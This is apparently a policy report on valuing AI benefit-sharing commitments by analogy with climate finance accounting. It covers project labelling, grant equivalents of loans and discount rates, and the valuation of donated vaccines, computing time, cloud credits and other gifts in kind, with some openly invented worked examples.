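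In 2023 another donor, which UNCTAD does not name, announced that it would automatically count as climate finance 30% of its humanitarian aid to the 10% of countries most vulnerable to climate change. UNCTAD reviewed 105 past programmes that the rule would probably have covered. Only two had climate shares above 30%, and most had no climate component.

Donors disagree about whether contributions to the Ukraine Energy Support Fund count as climate finance. The fund buys equipment and fuel, which can include natural gas, and repairs power systems after attacks. One donor counts part of its contribution on the grounds that Ukraine can rebuild "greener", while others count none of theirs. Both positions are defensible, so donors would treat the fund alike only if they used a common list of eligible activities.

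Mislabelling probably distorts the climate total less than the treatment of loans does. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update*, Oxfam's latest recalculation (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee et al., 2026), counts 30–50% of the funding for most projects with climate as a secondary objective, and 85–100% where it is the principal one. It attributes only the smaller part of the gap between its total and the official one to these stricter coefficients. But it keeps the donors' own markers, so the Moroccan institute would still be included, at a lower value.

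### Why governments never agreed on a definition

A common definition would have prevented many of these disputes. The working definition from the UNFCCC's Standing Committee on Finance covers finance that aims to cut emissions or reduce vulnerability to climate change, but it leaves each donor to decide what qualifies.

Most developing countries want a definition that binds every donor. According to Development Initiatives, developed countries have told the committee that they consider one unnecessary, and several have said they would not adopt it. Countries also disagree about what a definition should exclude. Joe Thwaites, a climate finance specialist at the American environmental group NRDC, told Gabbatiss and colleagues that developed countries oppose a definition that would exclude some financial instruments. Oil-producing states oppose one that would exclude fossil-fuel projects, and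 each group can block the limit it opposes.

The obstacle to agreeing on a list is political, since detailed lists already exist elsewhere. The EU and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations both publish lists of what counts as sustainable finance, and the Climate Bonds Initiative has one for bonds. Such lists let readers know what a total contains, though they can be crude. The bond list, for example, excludes all fossil-fuel investments, even those that would sharply cut emissions from a power station with no prospect of closing early.

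Donors probably found it harder to agree on what counts as climate finance because they already had their own methods and published totals. Any strict definition would have forced some of them to report lower figures. Few providers have published totals for AI support, so a strict list of eligible activities would force fewer of them to lower their figures now than in five years.

### Where AI begins and ends

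The OECD's current handbook for aid statistics lists eleven policy markers, on subjects from biodiversity to nutrition, but none for AI or digital technology more broadly. To estimate development finance for digitalisation in 2021, the OECD analyst Gualberti had to combine sector codes, keyword searches and tags for the UN's development goals. An OECD paper (2023) noted that even projects to train computing professionals could not be clearly identified in the organisation's database.

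The closest precedent is a digitalisation marker that the European Commission created for its own use. According to the OECD's *Guidelines on the European Commission Internal Digitalisation Marker* (2020), it scores projects 0, 1 or 2 and covers broadband, digital skills and online public services. A similar marker for AI would be easy to introduce, but a score of 1 would not show how much money is involved, which is also a flaw of the Rio markers. The OECD's purpose codes, which record the sector a project supports, are a better model. A donor can split one project among up to ten codes by assigning each a percentage, and the percentages must add up to 100.

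AI is also harder to fence off than climate. Every AI system needs electricity, cables and computers, and much ordinary software now includes some AI. An official could honestly mention AI in almost any digital project. A workable test is to imagine the project without AI and see which costs disappear. Consider four projects of $10 million each, with invented amounts:

- A fibre cable will carry AI traffic along with video calls and bank transfers. People would want it if AI did not exist, so nothing counts.
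- A data centre that runs AI for foreign customers is certainly an AI project, but most of the benefit goes abroad. If the owner reserves 5% of the capacity for local universities, at most $500,000 counts.
- A school laptop programme has a $200,000 course that teaches teachers to use AI. The course counts and the laptops do not.
- A health project has a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Adapting it to local languages, connecting it to clinic records and running it costs $400,000, and only that sum counts.

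The total is $1.1 million. If providers gave all four projects a secondary AI marker and used the climate coefficients, they would report between $12 million and $40 million.

There is a serious argument for counting internet cables. A village without internet or reliable power cannot use AI, and a provider that gets no credit for a cable may instead fund a chatbot that hardly anyone can reach. The commitment could therefore report enabling infrastructure on a separate line, excluded from the AI total. This would make the spending visible, but ministers will still prefer whichever line has a target, so parties that think cables matter more than chatbots should set a target for cables.

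### A rule for AI commitments

The climate finance record supports requiring providers to agree on a published list of eligible activities, count only the AI component of each project, use the same coefficient where they cannot separate that component, and publish their reasons for each project.

The list of eligible activities should also name exclusions. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, has a similar list of costs that its fund can cover. The AI list might include computing time for local researchers, datasets in local languages and AI training for civil servants, and exclude computing capacity for foreign customers and general connectivity. The parties will need to revise it often because the technology changes quickly. After each revision, providers should recalculate earlier years under the new version. Otherwise a longer list will look like more support, as it did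 in Britain. Providers should also screen every relevant project from the first year, so that nobody later mistakes better screening for growth in support.

Some costs are hard to separate, such as the hours a nurse spends testing the chatbot. For small projects, a common default of 10% of the budget would save paperwork. The figure is a judgement, at the low end of the 10–30% that climate donors often choose when they assess secondary projects individually. The default needs a limit, because a provider whose true share is 4% would gain by claiming 10%. Above $1 million, say, a project without an itemised budget should count as zero.

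The development banks' experience shows why providers must also publish their reasons. The banks do not use Rio markers and already report separate amounts for climate, but they publish little about individual projects. Gurresø and Jackson report an Oxfam estimate that the World Bank's climate finance could be overstated by as much as 40%. Outsiders cannot determine whether it is overstated without seeing how the bank arrived at its amounts.

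Each AI project should therefore have a public entry giving the list item it falls under, the cost of the AI component, the intended users and a link to the project documents. Development Initiatives recommends something similar for climate finance, with links to documents for projects above a certain value. Fuller descriptions would also make automatic checks more useful, since Borst and colleagues found their classifier agreed with donors more often when descriptions were longer. Someone also needs the power to correct entries. The OECD screens climate labels but cannot change those it thinks are wrong.

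Counting by component also has a weakness, because a genuine component can belong to a project that works against the goal. Proparco, a French development lender, attributes climate benefits to 20% of a €20 million loan to Cabo Verde's airports, for improvements such as LED lighting and renewable energy, but the airports' owner hopes to attract more flights. An AI data centre could likewise reserve computing time for a local university while taking scarce electricity from the surrounding town. The component test would give the provider credit for the computing time, so the parties would have to add such projects to the list of exclusions.

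## Valuing loans, guarantees and investments

Even if a whole project counts, the sum reported should depend on whether the recipient has to repay the money. A government that gives $100 million for flood defences doesn't get it back, while one that lends the same sum expects repayment with interest. Yet most climate finance providers report $100 million in both cases.

The UN reporting tables that governments have used since 2024 record loans at face value, and reporting the grant equivalent is optional. The tables do not specify a discount rate for calculating the grant equivalent, as OECD's *Modernising official development assistance (ODA)* (2025) explains, so two governments could report different figures for identical loans. According to Kowalzig and colleagues, the grant equivalent is optional only because developed countries resisted making it mandatory.

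Loans made up $69 billion of the $106 billion in public climate finance in 2024, according to Oxfam's *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*. The loan share could well grow, because DAC members' bilateral aid grants fell by 29.1% in 2025 while their loans fell by only 10.3% (OECD, 2026).

### How much of a loan is a gift

Suppose the $100 million loan runs for 20 years at 2% interest, and the borrower repays $5 million of the principal each year. It pays $7 million in the first year, including $2 million in interest, and $5.1 million in the last. The payments add up to $121 million, so in cash terms the lender gets back $21 million more than it lent.

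The lender still gives something up, because money due later is worth less than money today. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which its value shrinks. At 5%, the first payment of $7 million is worth $6.7 million today ($7 million divided by 1.05), and the last payment of $5.1 million is worth $1.9 million ($5.1 million divided by 1.05 twenty times). All 20 payments together are worth $77.4 million today. The grant equivalent is the $100 million lent minus this amount, or $22.6 million.

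There is also a shortcut. If the lender charged 5%, the repayments would be worth exactly $100 million today and the loan would contain no gift. By charging 2%, it gives up 3% of the outstanding balance every year. The grant equivalent is the present value of those yearly losses. For a loan with equal yearly repayments of principal, its share of the face value is:

Grant element = (1 − r/d) × (1 − A/n)

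Here r is the loan's interest rate, d is the discount rate and n is the number of years. A, the present value of $1 a year for n years, equals (1 − (1 + d)⁻ⁿ)/d. The first bracket measures how far the interest rate falls below the discount rate, and the second reflects how long the borrower keeps the money. The DAC's current rulebook, OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), has longer versions of the formula for other repayment schedules.

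With a discount rate of 5%, A is 12.46, the brackets are 0.600 and 0.377, and the grant element is 22.6%. With a rate of 9%, A falls to 9.13, the brackets rise to 0.778 and 0.544, and the grant element is 42.3%. The same loan therefore counts as $100 million, $42.3 million or $22.6 million, depending on the accounting method. Its terms are quite ordinary, since the average aid loan in 2022 ran for 24 years at 1.89%, according to the OECD's *Monitoring ODA grant equivalents* (2024).

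For aid statistics, the DAC uses discount rates of 9%, 7% and 6%, depending on the recipient's income. It also sets a minimum grant element, below which a loan does not count as aid.

| Recipient of the example loan | DAC discount rate | Grant element | Minimum to count as aid | Counted as aid | Counted as climate finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed or other low-income country | 9% | 42.3% | 45% | Nothing | $100 million |
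| Lower-middle-income country | 7% | 33.6% | 15% | $33.6 million | $100 million |
| Upper-middle-income country | 6% | 28.4% | 10% | $28.4 million | $100 million |

In the first row, cutting the interest rate from 2% to 1.5% would raise the grant element to 45.3%, and the provider could then count $45.3 million as aid. The minimum grant element therefore gives lenders a strong reason to offer the poorest countries better terms. Under climate finance rules, the same cut would cost the provider money without increasing its total.

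But counting grant equivalents does not guarantee that loans stay generous. The average interest rate on aid loans to the least developed countries rose from 0.35% in 2015 to 0.72% in 2022, and their grant element fell from 78% to 71%. Both grant elements are well above the minimum, so lenders could offer worse terms and still count the loans.

### The dispute over discount rates

The DAC agreed its discount rates in 2014. It started from 5%, a rate that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses, and added four, two or one percentage points for the risk that the borrower would not repay. Critics think the resulting rates are too high, which makes the repayments look less valuable and the gift look larger. Devpolicy Blog's *A note on current problems with ODA as a statistical measure* (2019) adds that the rates do not reflect the loan's currency, its length or the actual risk of lending to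 the country. The size of the error therefore differs between donors, so no single correction can fix it.

The risk premiums can be compared with experience. A lender that could earn 5% safely and charges 9% instead breaks even if it loses about 3.7% of its money a year (1 − 1.05/1.09). Ritchie (2020), in *Mismeasuring ODA*, compared these implied losses with the share of outstanding aid debt that donors actually forgave each year between 2003 and 2018:

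| Borrowers | Yearly loss implied by the DAC's rate | Debt forgiven each year |
|---|---|---|
| Least developed and other low-income countries | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The DAC's allowance for the poorest countries was about right, or slightly low. For middle-income countries, which received around 85% of the lending in 2018, it was at least six times too high. When Ritchie recalculated the grant equivalent of 2018 bilateral aid loans using actual losses and a safe rate of 2%, it fell from about $9 billion to about $4 billion. Much of that drop must come from the 2% rate, which was generous to donors in 2020 but would be too low for many of them now.

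The alternative is to start from what the provider pays to borrow and add a margin for default. Kowalzig and colleagues start with the rates the OECD publishes for aid tied to exports, which follow the yields on governments' long-term bonds. They subtract a commercial margin of one percentage point, then add zero to three points depending on the recipient's risk class. If future losses in middle-income countries are as low as those Ritchie found, even these margins overstate the lenders' effort.

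In its defence, the OECD says the DAC deliberately chose stability over precision. If rates followed the market, a loan on given terms might count as aid one year, fail the next and count again the year after, making aid budgets hard to plan. This is a good argument where there is a minimum grant element, because a small change in the rate can cut a loan's counted value from $45 million to nothing. Without a minimum, the same change would only raise or lower the value slightly.

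The OECD also argues that the choice of rate has little effect, since loans are less than a tenth of aid when measured by grant equivalent. That may be true of aid as a whole, but the choice could have more effect on public climate finance, 65% of which is loans.

The currency of a loan matters because borrowing costs differ between currencies. A loan at 1% is a much larger concession from a government that borrows at 4% than from one that borrows at 1.5%. In 2024, Japan's concessional climate loans had an average grant element of 69.7% at the DAC's discount rates but 41.9% at rates based on Japan's borrowing costs. Germany's figures were 23.2% and 24.0%.

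Both methods credit the lender in advance for the risk that a loan will go bad. If the lender later forgives the loan and counts the relief as new support, it may be credited twice for the same loss. The OECD says this does not happen in aid statistics because only the additional concession counts, and it is capped. But Ritchie (2020), in *New DAC Rules on Debt Relief*, found that a loan can score as much as a grant even if the borrower repays part or all of it. Roodman (2014), in *Straightening the Measuring Stick*, proposed crediting lenders for default risk only if the contract shares that risk, for example by lowering payments after an economic shock.

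### Oxfam's recalculation

Oxfam's method applies rates based on borrowing costs to all climate finance. Kowalzig and colleagues count only the climate share of each project, with grants at full value and loans at their grant equivalent. They estimate that developed countries' effort in 2024 was between $32.5 billion and $44.5 billion, compared with the official figure of $136.7 billion. The table gives their unrounded figures.

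| Channel, 2024 | Reported | Oxfam's estimate of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral finance | $43.9 billion | $18.9–28.0 billion |
| Multilateral development banks | $50.5 billion | $9.9–11.3 billion |
| Climate funds and other multilateral bodies | $7.2 billion | $4.0–5.4 billion |
| Export credits | $4.6 billion | 0 |
| Mobilised private finance | $30.6 billion | 0 |
| Total | $136.7 billion | $32.7–44.7 billion |

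The development banks account for about $40 billion of the difference, more than any other channel. Some of their loans have a negative grant element, which means the lender can expect a profit after paying its own borrowing costs and allowing for defaults. The average was −4.6% for the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the part of the World Bank that lends on near-market terms, and −20.5% for the European Investment Bank's non-concessional loans. These profits are modelled rather than booked. Concessional loans from the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for poorer countries, have a grant element of 56% to 74%. A single figure for "bank lending" therefore combines loans that are mostly gift with loans that contain none.

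Oxfam counts export credits, guarantees and equity (shares in companies) as zero because their returns are too unpredictable to calculate in advance and governments design them to be commercially viable. It also counts mobilised private finance as zero, because a private investor's money is not government assistance. Zero is reasonable for private money but a rough assumption for the other instruments, since a government can lose its whole stake in a company or charge too little for a guarantee.

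The estimate also relies heavily on averages. Published loan terms were good enough to calculate grant elements for only twelve provider countries, so Kowalzig and colleagues applied a weighted average to the rest. For several banks, they had to use the general terms on the banks' websites. They could not use governments' reports to the UN because those reports omit the loan terms.

Oxfam said in its press release that rich countries overstated the "true value" of their finance by around $100 billion. That claim goes further than the method supports. Kowalzig and colleagues write that the reported figures are not wrong but measure something other than effort. The $100 billion did arrive, but recipients will have to repay much of it, and some of it is private investment.

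The choice of discount rate now affects the result much less than it did. Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues found in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2024 Update* (2024) that the effort in bilateral loans for 2022 was less than half of what the DAC's rates would give. By 2024 the share was 82%. The main reason they give is that governments' borrowing costs have risen towards the DAC's fixed rates.

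The sharp fall in Japan's climate finance in 2024 is probably another reason the two methods' results moved closer. Japan accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining gap between them on bilateral finance. At the DAC's rates, its effort fell from between $7.9 billion and $9.7 billion in 2023 to between $2.0 billion and $2.9 billion in 2024. With fewer Japanese loans in the total, the gap would have narrowed even if interest rates had not changed.

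In 2024, replacing the DAC's discount rates with Oxfam's lowered the estimated total by about a tenth. Replacing face value with either kind of grant equivalent, along with Oxfam's other adjustments, cut the total by at least 60%. Negotiators who can't push for both changes should therefore secure grant equivalents first and argue about the rate afterwards. The rate will matter more again if borrowing costs fall.

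### What face value is good for

Providers have a good argument for counting loans at face value. A country that borrows $100 million can build $100 million of flood defences, whatever the loan costs the lender. A total based on grant equivalents would record less than a quarter of that amount. Japan also prefers loans because they encourage recipients to take ownership of projects and weigh less on its own budget, according to Donor Tracker's *OECD's new way of counting ODA loans*. The smaller burden lets Japan lend more than it could give away, but it also means a loan should count as a smaller sacrifice than a grant of the same size.

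Cheap loans are valuable to borrowers even when they cost the lender nothing. Governments of low-income and least developed countries paid an average of 8.4% interest on their bonds in 2025, according to Global Policy Forum's *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow* (2026). A development bank that can borrow cheaply may offer much better terms and still cover its costs.

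Separating provider effort (what support costs the giver) from recipient benefit (what it is worth to the receiver) makes the argument over loans easier to settle. The same formula can measure both, using different discount rates. The rate for effort is the provider's borrowing cost plus a margin for default, 5% in this example. The rate for benefit is the one the recipient would otherwise pay, here 8.4%. The table compares three loans of $100 million, each repaid over 20 years in equal instalments of principal.

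| Interest rate on the loan | Face value | Provider effort | Recipient benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | $22.6 million | $39.9 million |
| 5% | $100 million | 0 | $21.2 million |
| 8.4% | $100 million | −$25.6 million | 0 |

All three would add $100 million to a climate finance total. The 5% loan resembles much development bank lending. It helps the borrower, as the banks argue, even though Oxfam is right that it involves no effort. The 8.4% loan is an ordinary commercial loan, but a country that cannot sell bonds at any price might still welcome it.

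The DAC's 9% discount rate for the poorest countries measures benefit fairly well. It gives the 2% loan a grant equivalent of $42.3 million, close to the $39.9 million in the table. But the DAC presents grant equivalents as a measure of donor effort, which helps to explain why critics find them inflated.

Face value is also a flawed measure of what recipients can invest, because it leaves out repayments. Suppose a provider makes one loan like the 2% example every year. From the twenty-first year on, it lends $100 million a year and collects $121 million a year from its earlier loans. It would still report $100 million of climate finance annually, even though its borrowers together pay it $21 million more each year than they receive.

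Aid statistics used to avoid this by counting a loan in full and then subtracting the repayments. When the DAC switched to grant equivalents for 2018, Japan's aid for that year was 40.8% higher than under the old method, partly because repayments on its many older loans no longer reduced the total. The DAC now plans a tool to show each recipient country's net finance, including the cost of servicing its debts, according to the OECD's *Consultations on the DAC Review Process* (2026). The plans do not mention the discount rates.

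### Financing AI with loans, shares and guarantees

The face-value problem could easily recur in AI commitments. If providers met the UN's $3 billion target for a Global Fund for AI entirely with loans on the same terms as the 2% example, they would give away about $680 million.

A data centre's building may last for decades, but its chips, unlike flood defences, will be out of date within a few years, so a sensible lender would finance them over a shorter period. A five-year loan of $100 million at 2%, again discounted at 5%, has a grant equivalent of only $8.0 million, because the borrower keeps the money so briefly. A 20-year loan for the same chips would have a larger grant equivalent, but the country would still be paying for them long after it had replaced them. Providers should therefore list the loan for the chips separately from the loan for the building, so that a lender cannot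 apply the building's long repayment period to the whole sum.

Export credit needs a stricter limit. A government's export agency might lend another country's ministry money to buy chips from one of the government's own companies, or guarantee a private bank's loan for the purchase. The DAC excludes export credit guarantees from aid, but the official climate total includes export credits. As with any subsidised export, only the subsidy could count. DAC rules already let donors record an interest subsidy as an aid grant if their aid authorities have checked the deal's likely effect on development. The buyer also needs to know whether the same chips were cheaper elsewhere, since a supplier can recover the subsidy by raising the price.

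Equity is the hardest to value. Suppose a government's development lender buys $10 million of shares in a language-technology company in a low-income country. Under the DAC's current rules, the lender can estimate the grant element from its returns on shares it has sold over the past ten years, using a discount rate of 13% for the poorest countries. If its earlier investments typically doubled in value over ten years, it could report $4.1 million of aid on a purchase that it expected to return $20 million, while Oxfam would count none of the purchase as aid.

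The 13% rate rewards the lender for taking a risk that others avoid, which is a legitimate aim. But DAC members do not have to disclose the expected return or holding period, so an outsider cannot check the $4.1 million. Until they do, zero is the safer figure for an AI commitment, with the $10 million shown separately. Investors who agree in a published contract to cap their return or bear the first losses could be an exception, because the value of these concessions can be estimated.

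A provider pays nothing when it signs a guarantee. Suppose a government guarantees a $50 million private loan to a data-centre company in a lower-middle-income country. The DAC's reference rate for the guarantor's costs and risk is 3.5% a year. If the government charges a fee of 1.5% a year, it gives away roughly $1 million in the first year, and less in later years as the company repays the loan. Reporting the full $50 million would overstate the government's first-year effort fiftyfold.

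### What AI lenders should publish

Providers that lend under an AI benefit-sharing commitment should publish the terms of every loan, count only its grant equivalent towards the commitment, and show the face value beside it. The terms include the currency, the interest rate and fees, the dates of payment and repayment, and any requirement to buy from the provider's companies. Anyone with a spreadsheet can use these terms to reproduce the grant equivalent.

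The parties should agree on how to set the discount rate before the first loan. The rate should reflect the provider's long-term borrowing cost in the loan's currency on the day of signing, plus a default margin from a common table. Fixing the rate for the life of each loan would keep the loan's counted value from changing with market interest rates. A loan signed a year later on the same terms might count for more or less, but only if its cost to the provider had changed.

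Loans with a negative grant element should count as zero, but the negative figure should still be shown. Subtracting the expected profit on these loans from the provider's grant total would discourage development banks from making loans like the 5% one, which recipients value. If recipients want more such lending, they could ask for a separate lending target, measured at face value, and a yearly figure for repayments.

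Confidentiality will be the main obstacle. DAC rules keep the interest rates on loans to private companies and the fees on guarantees secret, and many borrowers in AI will be companies. A provider that withholds the terms should count the loan as zero, even if it has good commercial reasons for withholding them. A provider that forgives an AI loan should also not count the relief as new support, because it already received credit for the risk of default through the default margin.

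## Valuing donated computing power, model access and training

When a company gives a university a year of computing time, the only figure available for its value may be a price that the company set itself. A loan contract at least states the amount of money lent. Climate finance accounting is of little help in valuing such donations, because almost all climate finance is money.

The closest documented dispute concerns COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021 rich countries found they had bought more doses than they needed. They gave some of the surplus to poorer countries, and most donors wanted to count the gifts as aid. Surplus vaccines resemble spare computing time in that donors had acquired them for their own use, buyers paid very different prices, and doses not used in time were lost.

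### What a surplus vaccine was worth

Under DAC rules, donors value a gift in kind at the market price on the day they hand it over or, if there is no such price, at what they paid. Neither worked well for vaccines, whose prices still ranged from $2 to $40 a dose in 2022, according to OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2022). An early proposal was $3 a dose, but OECD officials later recommended $6.72, an average price Gavi calculated for COVAX, the international scheme supplying vaccines to poorer countries. A government that gave a million doses would then get the same credit as one that gave COVAX the money to buy a million.

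Critics replied that the two governments had not made the same sacrifice. Some researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, argued that giving away surplus doses cost donors nothing extra. The center's *ODA Rules Must Ensure that Vaccine Donations Count for the Poor* explains that governments had already paid for these doses and were unlikely to use them before they expired. Another of the center's articles proposed counting only the costs of transport and legal liability.

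If the donor had no other use for the doses, zero is a good estimate of what the gift cost, but it greatly understates what the doses were worth to people who had no vaccine. The $6.72 was closer to their value to recipients, but donors were entering it in a statistic that the DAC presents as a measure of donor effort.

The price recorded for vaccines also affected other aid. Britain had fixed its aid budget at 0.5% of national income, so every dollar it recorded for vaccines left a dollar less for everything else. It had promised 100 million doses, and the Center for Global Development's *The Vaccine Mark-Up* estimated that it had paid about $4.40 for each. Recording them at $6.72 would have let the government cut other aid by $232 million more than the doses had cost. The $6.72 also included shipping and syringes, which the proposed rules let donors report again as separate costs.

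The DAC never agreed on a price per dose, because Hungary had bought more expensive vaccines and wanted to use what it had paid. OECD officials issued $6.72 a dose as guidance and asked donors that had paid less to adjust their totals. Ritchie found in *Counting excess vaccine donations as ODA inflated aid in 2021* that the results varied widely. The United States, the Netherlands, Australia and Luxembourg counted nothing. Czechia recorded an average of $3.97 a dose, Britain about $4.50 and Hungary $10.59, while eight countries used exactly $6.72.

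Japan, one of the eight, had donated only AstraZeneca's vaccine. Czechia, Belgium and Hungary recorded that vaccine at about $2.10 a dose, so either Japan had paid more than three times as much or it had not adjusted its figure.

Donors counted $2.3 billion as aid for nearly 357 million surplus Covid-19 vaccine doses in 2021, or about $6.44 a dose, according to the news site Devex. The OECD says its guidance prevented inflated figures, since many donors had paid more than the guidance's price of $6.72 a dose. That defence is fair if the purchase price is the right benchmark, but donors had spent that money to protect their own citizens.

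The United States had wanted donors to stop counting surplus doses as aid after 2021, Devex reported, but they could still count them in 2022. Since 2023, according to the OECD's *COVID-19 related activities in official development assistance (ODA)*, surplus doses have counted only if a developing country or an international health body asked for them, and they should arrive with at least six months of shelf life. Donations had already fallen from their peak by 2023.

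UNCTAD reports that one government, which it does not name, also counted some of its surplus vaccine doses as climate adaptation finance. The Development Initiatives report that UNCTAD cites describes a related case, in which many countries helped pay to develop a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 but only Japan marked its contribution as having adaptation as a secondary aim.

### Four values for one hour of computing

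An hour of donated computing time has at least four possible values:

- The list price is what the company advertises.
- The transaction price is what customers actually pay, after any discounts.
- The marginal cost is what the company spends or gives up by supplying this particular hour.
- The value in use is what the hour is worth to the recipient.

Advertised prices and the prices customers actually pay can differ considerably, even for a standard product. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price for an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, was $3.53. An index of completed rentals was $2.74, 22% lower, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples and periods, so the gap is only a rough guide to the usual discount.

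The marginal cost of a donated hour depends mainly on whether the processor would otherwise be idle. Suppose running an idle processor draws an extra kilowatt and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The donated hour then costs the company 10 cents, and reporting it at $3.53 overstates the company's cost by a factor of about 35. If the data centre is full, the company has to turn away a customer who would have paid $2.74, so the hour costs it that much.

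Evidence is mixed on whether scarce or idle capacity is more common. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud provider raised its hourly prices for four Nvidia processors by 17% to 21% in October, which suggests that capacity was scarce. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Companies will find it easiest to donate computing time when they have processors that nobody wants to rent. Full credit for those hours would partly compensate them for building too much. Critics had a similar concern about surplus vaccines, fearing that credit for donating them would encourage hoarding.

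Donated spare capacity should be valued at marginal cost, although companies can reasonably object that this leaves out the billions they spend on data centres and on training models. No company could survive if all its customers paid only for electricity, but the company had already spent those billions to serve paying customers, and donating spare capacity doesn't add to them. If a company builds capacity specially for developing countries, the full cost of that capacity should count, in the same way that donors could count what they paid for vaccines bought specifically for poorer countries.

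Value in use is the hardest to observe. A doctor might save a life with an hour of donated computing, but if the hospital could have bought that hour for $2.74, the gift saved it that amount. The transaction price is therefore a sensible upper limit on the gift's value. The value is lower if the recipient would rather have had the cash, as a clinic without reliable internet probably would.

### A $100 million gift of credits

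Cloud credits are a prepaid balance that a customer can spend on a company's computing services, usually before a set date. Suppose a company gives universities in developing countries credits with a list price of $100 million, and the universities use 40% of them before they expire. Other customers pay half the list price, and supplying the service costs the company 30% of that discounted price.

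| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Credits at list price | | $100 million |
| Credits used before expiry | 40% of $100 million | $40 million |
| Recipient benefit | Half of $40 million | $20 million |
| Provider effort | 30% of $20 million | $6 million |

The announced figure is five times the benefit and almost 17 times the effort. These inputs are invented, and other assumptions would narrow the gap. If customers paid 78% of the list price, as they did in the October figures for the H100, the benefit would be $31 million and the effort $9.3 million. If the data centre were full, each hour the universities used would displace a paying customer, so the effort would rise to $20 million.

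Both results vary in direct proportion to the share of credits used, which is also the hardest figure for outsiders to find. No public data appear to exist on how many donated AI credits expire unused, although any company that meters its customers' use could publish them. Recipients cannot always use what they are given. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, said it could not use most of the vaccine doses it had received, partly because poor transport made them hard to distribute, according to the Center for Global Development. A university may likewise have credits but no engineer to set up the work, or may win its research funding only after the credits expire.

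The example also gives a reason to favour gifts in kind. The company gives up $6 million and the universities gain computing worth $20 million. If it gave them $6 million in cash instead, they could buy only that much computing at market prices. Under a commitment that counts only effort, the company gets the same credit for either gift, although the donated computing is worth more than three times as much to the universities.

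Although there is a case for counting the benefit of a donation toward a target, it seems better to count what the donation cost the company and publish the benefit beside it. If the benefit counted, companies could meet the target most cheaply by giving away whatever they had to spare, whether or not poorer countries had much need of it. A $20 million gift of credits that cost $6 million would also count the same as a $20 million grant.

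### Chips, subscriptions, staff and courses

Other gifts need to be valued the same way, although the gap between the announced figure and the donor's effort varies widely. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Gift | Announced value | Recipient benefit | Provider effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 used processors, bought for $25,000 each and now worth $8,000 | $25 million | $8 million | $8 million |
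| A year's model subscription for 100,000 teachers, at a list price of $20 a month | $24 million | $3 million | $0.9 million |
| 1,000 days of engineers' time, at a billing rate of $2,400 a day | $2.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| One million places on an online course with a $50 fee | $50 million | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| Total | $101.4 million | $12.4 million | $10 million |

Donated chips are the simplest case because the company could have sold them. Their second-hand price on the day of transfer measures both what the company gave up and what the recipient saved, as long as the recipient has the electricity and cooling to run them. The price the company originally paid is irrelevant, and rental prices are little help because they do not show what a used chip would sell for.

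For the subscriptions, the table assumes that 25,000 of the teachers use the service, that a large customer could buy each subscription for $10 a month, and that each active user costs the company $3 a month. If the company already offers a free version, the teachers gain only the difference between that and the paid one, so donating access to the free version gives them nothing.

In this example, the engineers cost their employer $800 a day in salary and overheads. The $2,400 includes profit, which the company gave up only if the engineers had other clients waiting. The benefit is lower than the effort because a local firm could have done the same work for $400 a day. If nobody nearby has the skills, the local rate is the wrong comparison, and sending engineers from abroad may still be worthwhile.

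Offering an online course to one more person costs almost nothing. In the example, 50,000 people finish the course, and each could have taken a comparable one for $20. The provider's effort is the $300,000 it spends on translation and tutors. Counting enrolments at the full fee would value that effort at $50 million.

### Dollars, processor hours or current models

A multi-year promise also needs a unit that keeps its meaning as prices and technology change. Suppose a company promises $10 million of H100 time a year for five years, valued at the transaction price. At $2.74 an hour, that buys about 3.6 million hours in the first year. If the price then falls by 25% a year, the same amount will buy 11.5 million hours in the fifth year.

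If the company had instead promised 3.6 million hours a year, its fifth-year gift would fulfill the promise but be worth only $3.2 million, less than a third of the original value. The hours would also be less useful, because by then most researchers would probably want newer processors.

Prices can also rise, as Nebius's did in October. After a 20% increase, a $10 million promise buys about 17% fewer hours. A company that had instead promised hours and valued them at its own list price could report 20% more support for the same service.

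The third option is to promise access to current models. This suits recipients best, since a school given free use of a named model may find it obsolete after two years. But the commitment needs to define "current", or the company could offer its smallest model, or its best one with a limit of ten questions a day. A workable definition is that recipients get the same models, release dates and usage limits as customers on a named paid plan. The cost of that is hard to predict, so companies will want to cap the number of users.

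A commitment that also includes grants and loans has to state its total in dollars, and providers should value each year's gifts at that year's prices. Each grant of computing lasting more than a year should guarantee a minimum quantity. The dollar amount then protects the recipient when prices fall, and the minimum does so when they rise. The provider would bear both risks, so some companies will promise less at the start, but that is better than a larger promise that shrinks each year.

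### Gifts that return to the giver

Aid is "tied" if the recipient has to spend it on goods or services from the donor's country. Cloud credits are even more restrictive, because the recipient can spend them with only one company. A university cannot take its credits to a cheaper supplier, so the transaction price used to value them should come from the whole market rather than the donor's own sales.

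Credits can also bring in business for the company that donates them. A university that builds its systems around one company's tools must either start paying when the credits run out or rebuild those systems with another provider's tools. If a gift that cost the company $6 million leads to $10 million of profit on later sales, it has served as profitable marketing. Many recipients might still welcome such a gift. The UN's proposed service for matching gifts with countries openly offers companies access to new markets in return.

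Nobody can calculate those later profits when the company makes the gift. The parties could still exclude promotional credits that a company offers to any new customer. They could also require donors to let recipients move their data and any models they have trained to another supplier without charge.

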